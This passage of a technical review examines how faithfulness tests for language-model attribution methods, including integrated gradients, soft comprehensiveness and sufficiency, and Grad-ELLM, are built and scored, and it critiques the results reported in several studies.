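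Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest score first, and measuring the area under the curve of the response's probability (lower is better). They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each of three datasets. CAGE improved IG's result in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the area fell from 0.474 to 0.412.

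Part of IG's weakness on generated text comes from how testers combine its scores, not from the scores themselves. But CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which removes any record of tokens that counted against the response.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model that learned the date of the Cassini launch in training could answer "1997" even after the tester deletes the year from the passage. The deletion test would then show no effect, and an attribution that ranked the year first would look unfaithful.

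This is the same kind of redundancy as with "great" and "liked", except that one of the two sources is in the model's weights, where the tester can't erase it. The same function, $x + m - xm$, describes it if $x$ is 1 when the passage gives the year and $m$ is 1 when the model's weights encode it. With $m$ fixed at 1, the output is 1 for any $x$, so the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG are all zero. IG gave each word 0.5 in the earlier example because its path removed both words, but here the path removes only the text.

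A result of zero shows that the model didn't need the passage, but not that it didn't use it. The model may have copied the year from the passage and would have relied on memory only if the year had been missing. Erasing a supplied document therefore can't settle whether an answer came from it.

The problem is likely to affect WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies that several of these studies use. Rezaee and colleagues split each person's data into separate statements and told the models to write a biography from those statements alone, without outside knowledge. The instruction should help, but it can't remove what a model has memorized. A tester could also measure the response's probability with all the evidence removed and exclude cases where it is still high, or use data about invented people.

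### Erasing part of an embedding

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every token in the rationale alike, so two attributions that choose the same two tokens but rank them differently get identical scores at that level. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras addressed this for classifiers by erasing each token in proportion to its score. They also hoped that partial erasure would produce less unfamiliar inputs than removing whole tokens.

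Let $a_i$ be the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, a program keeps each number in the token's embedding with probability $a_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with probability $1 - a_i$. Writing $x'$ and $\bar{x}'$ for the two altered texts and $D$ for the null difference, the fall in probability when the whole input is zero, the measures are

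$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ p(x) - p(x')\bigr)}{D}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ p(x) - p(\bar{x}')\bigr)}{D}$$

Higher is better for both.

A model may not treat a partly erased embedding as a weaker version of the same word. If the entries are of similar size, keeping a share $a$ of them leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is about $\sqrt{a}$, or 0.71 when half are erased. Such a vector probably never represented a word during training, unless training included random dropout of this kind.

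Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard measures by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure rates a real attribution above random scores. They used four datasets with BERT-type classifiers.

| Measure | Gradient-times-input, hard | Gradient-times-input, soft | IG, hard | IG, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.428 | 0.516 |
| Sufficiency | 0.300 | 0.444 | 0.368 | 0.467 |

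The soft measures scored higher in every comparison, but random guessing would score 0.5. Chan and colleagues had found a diagnosticity of about 0.77 for hard comprehensiveness with BERT. Ties may explain part of the gap, since the normalized measures set negative differences to zero and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. Either way, these results give only weak support for trusting the soft measures.

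Zhao and Shan adapted them to generated text, where there is no small set of labels whose probability a tester could track. They compare the model's whole next-token distribution before and after erasure, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{v} \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $v$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ before and after erasure. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when the whole input is set to zero. Soft comprehensiveness becomes $H(P, P_{\bar{x}'})/H_0$, and soft sufficiency becomes $\max(0,\ H_0 - H(P, P_{x'}))/H_0$.

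A test that uses the Hellinger distance between next-word distributions also measures changes in the probabilities of words other than the one being explained. Suppose the model gives "1997" and "October" a probability of 0.5 each, and after erasure gives "1997" and "the" 0.5 each. The Hellinger distance is 0.71, although the probability of "1997" hasn't changed. An attribution that explains why the model wrote "1997" can thus score higher or lower because of effects on other words.

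The distance also has no sign, so a rise in the generated token's probability counts in favor of the attribution just as a fall would. Erasing a word that opposed the token causes such a rise. Ordinary deletion tests penalize unsigned scores such as the gradient norm for removing opposing words early, but a test using this distance does not.

### Controlling how many words the test keeps

Huang and Chan found a flaw in the soft measures. An attribution whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, whether or not it ranks the tokens well. They showed the effect with Llama on IMDb film reviews:

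| Scores | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Expected number of words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Gradient | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.086 | 0.006 | 19 |
| IG | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |

Random scores beat IG on sufficiency, but they kept more than four times as many words. The same scores also determine how many words the comprehensiveness test removes. IG matched random scores on that test while removing far fewer words, which suggests that the words it removed were more influential. However, all of these values are too close to zero to support a ranking.

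The flaw may also have affected the diagnosticity results for the soft measures. If the random scores were higher on average than the real ones, they had an unfair advantage in both tests, so the soft measures' true diagnosticity could be higher than reported.

The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of the new scores equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

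For example, suppose one method scores three words 0.64, 0.04 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The first would keep 0.69 words on average, and the second 1.1. Raising the first method's scores to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ changes them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which also add up to 1.1. The order of the words stays the same, because a positive power never reverses the order of two scores.

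Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. They averaged the results of 15 random erasures for each text and value of $\pi$.

The corrected test still depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. If two methods each keep one of two words on average, a method that scores the words 0.9 and 0.1 keeps the more important word far more often than one that scores them 0.6 and 0.4. Huang and Chan regard this as a strength because methods do better on the test when their scores work as probabilities of importance. But gradient scores aren't meant to be probabilities, so a gradient method can rank the words correctly and still do badly.

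Their version also differs from the original in that it makes one random draw per token and keeps or zeroes the whole embedding. Each altered text is therefore an ordinary erasure, and only the average over many erasures is soft. The erased tokens become zero vectors, which were among the more disruptive replacement functions in Hase, Xie and Bansal's experiment. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

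### Gradients after the correction

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets (IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ) and two with open-ended responses (TellMeWhy, which asks questions about short stories, and WikiBio). The IMDb and SST2 samples had 2,000 texts each. IG used 16 steps. A further experiment used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table gives the average area over the five datasets, where higher is better.

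| Measure and model | Random | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama 8B | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.458 |
| Sufficiency, Llama 70B | 0.510 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.372 | 0.366 |

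On sufficiency, all three gradient methods beat random scores on average with every model, and on each of the five datasets with the two smaller models. The differences among the three methods are small and change from model to model, so these results don't justify IG's longer running time. On IMDb with Llama 8B, IG took 6.45 seconds per text, compared with 0.63 for the other two.

The gradient methods clearly beat random scores on comprehensiveness only with Llama 8B, and much of that lead comes from BoolQ. On that dataset, random scores reached 1.888 and the gradient methods reached between 2.153 and 2.221, while no value on the other four datasets exceeded 0.77. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from about 0.09 to about 0.04.

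A value near 2 means that partial erasure moved the model's distribution about twice as far as zeroing the whole input did. As with Carton and colleagues' normalization, this can happen when the model gives the same answer to an empty input, which is plausible for a yes-or-no task such as BoolQ. Averaging such values with the others gives BoolQ far too much weight.

Random scores had higher comprehensiveness than all three gradient methods on SST2 with both smaller models, on IMDb with Llama 8B, and on WikiBio with Mistral. This reverses the pattern in ERASER, where comprehensiveness gave the stronger evidence for gradients.

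The soft measures are only partly responsible for the reversal. Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted class differed from the original. On IMDb with Llama, IG got 0.169 in the deletion test, where higher is better, and random token scores got 0.177. In the insertion test, where lower is better, IG got 0.128 and random scores got 0.172. Gradient methods beat random scores on insertion for every dataset and both models, but consistently beat them on deletion only for BoolQ.

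Carton and colleagues found redundancy in evidence for sentiment, which could produce this pattern because redundancy improves sufficiency scores and worsens comprehensiveness scores. This explanation fits the long reviews in IMDb better than the short sentences in SST2.

In the curves for SST2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50 and 65% of the words. When it kept fewer, the highest-scored words preserved the output no better than random ones. This is discouraging for users who read only the top few words of an attribution. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context to do the task or the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

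On comprehensiveness, some methods had an advantage only when the test removed at least 60% of the words ($\pi \geq 0.6$). Huang and Chan describe this too as an advantage when the test keeps most of the words, but in their formulas $\pi$ is the share of words removed in the comprehensiveness test.

Another experiment by Huang and Chan suggests one reason for the poor comprehensiveness results. Erasing tokens shifts the model's attention to the remaining ones, which can also change the output. Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values. With Mistral, all three gradient methods then beat random scores on comprehensiveness on four of the five datasets, all except SST2. With Llama, they clearly did so on the two open-ended datasets. Gradient scores may be better at identifying which tokens supply content than at predicting what happens once attention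 shifts. The ordinary test is closer to what a user would see after editing a prompt, because models reassign their attention when the prompt changes.

Huang and Chan designed these tests alongside a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with all three models. However, they used the same measures to choose how many layers it should use for each dataset and model, and did not describe any such tuning for the gradient baselines. This makes Grad-ELLM's lead less convincing but doesn't affect the comparison between gradients and random scores.

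### Gradients against methods that alter the text

Walker and Ewetz compared IG with methods that score by altering the prompt. One replaces each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and records the fall in the response's log-probability. Context length probing, as they implement it, makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the two 8B models, without CAGE.

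| Model and dataset | IG | Sentence replacement | Context length probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.474 | 0.341 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B, Facts | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.395 | 0.305 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3 8B, Facts | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| Qwen 3 8B, Math | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.161 |

Across the four models, context length probing beat IG in all 12 combinations and sentence replacement beat it in 10. Both methods have the advantage of using the same replacement as the test. IG also had some advantage, because its baseline was the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. IG scores individual tokens, which the researchers averaged over each sentence, while the other two methods scored whole sentences. The study has no random baseline, so it can't show whether IG beat chance.

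IG looks better on a different measure from the same study. For Math, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and checked whether each original sentence received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. IG met this condition more often than sentence replacement did with three of the four models. With Qwen 3 8B, for example, IG met it for 58% of the original sentences and sentence replacement for 23%.

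However, an uninformative attribution that gives every sentence the same score could get a perfect result. If a prompt has three original sentences and two irrelevant ones, an equal share among the originals is 1/3, so any share from 1/6 to 1/2 passes. Equal scores give each of the five sentences a share of 1/5, so every original sentence passes. IG's higher result may therefore mean only that its scores were more even.

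Rezaee and colleagues tested whether attributions agree with a simple text-matching program that links each sentence of a biography to the facts it resembles. The top sentence from gradient-times-input was among the program's top choices in 16% of cases, and the top sentence from GradientSHAP in 35%. They attribute this low agreement to the way gradients spread over individual tokens. But a method that removes one sentence at a time and measures the effect agreed with the program even less often, in 13% of cases. That method directly measures how the model responds to a missing sentence, so low agreement with the program is little evidence that an attribution is unfaithful.

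*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares gradient-times-input and GradientSHAP with its own method on comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and infidelity. Its method scores a prompt token by how much more probable the response is with that token than with the alternatives the model predicts in its place. This method was the best or close to it in most cases. The comparison covers only seven prompts, adapted from existing benchmarks, so one unusual prompt could change the ranking of the methods. It covers six models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The deletion test replaces tokens with others, which may favor a score also computed by replacing tokens.
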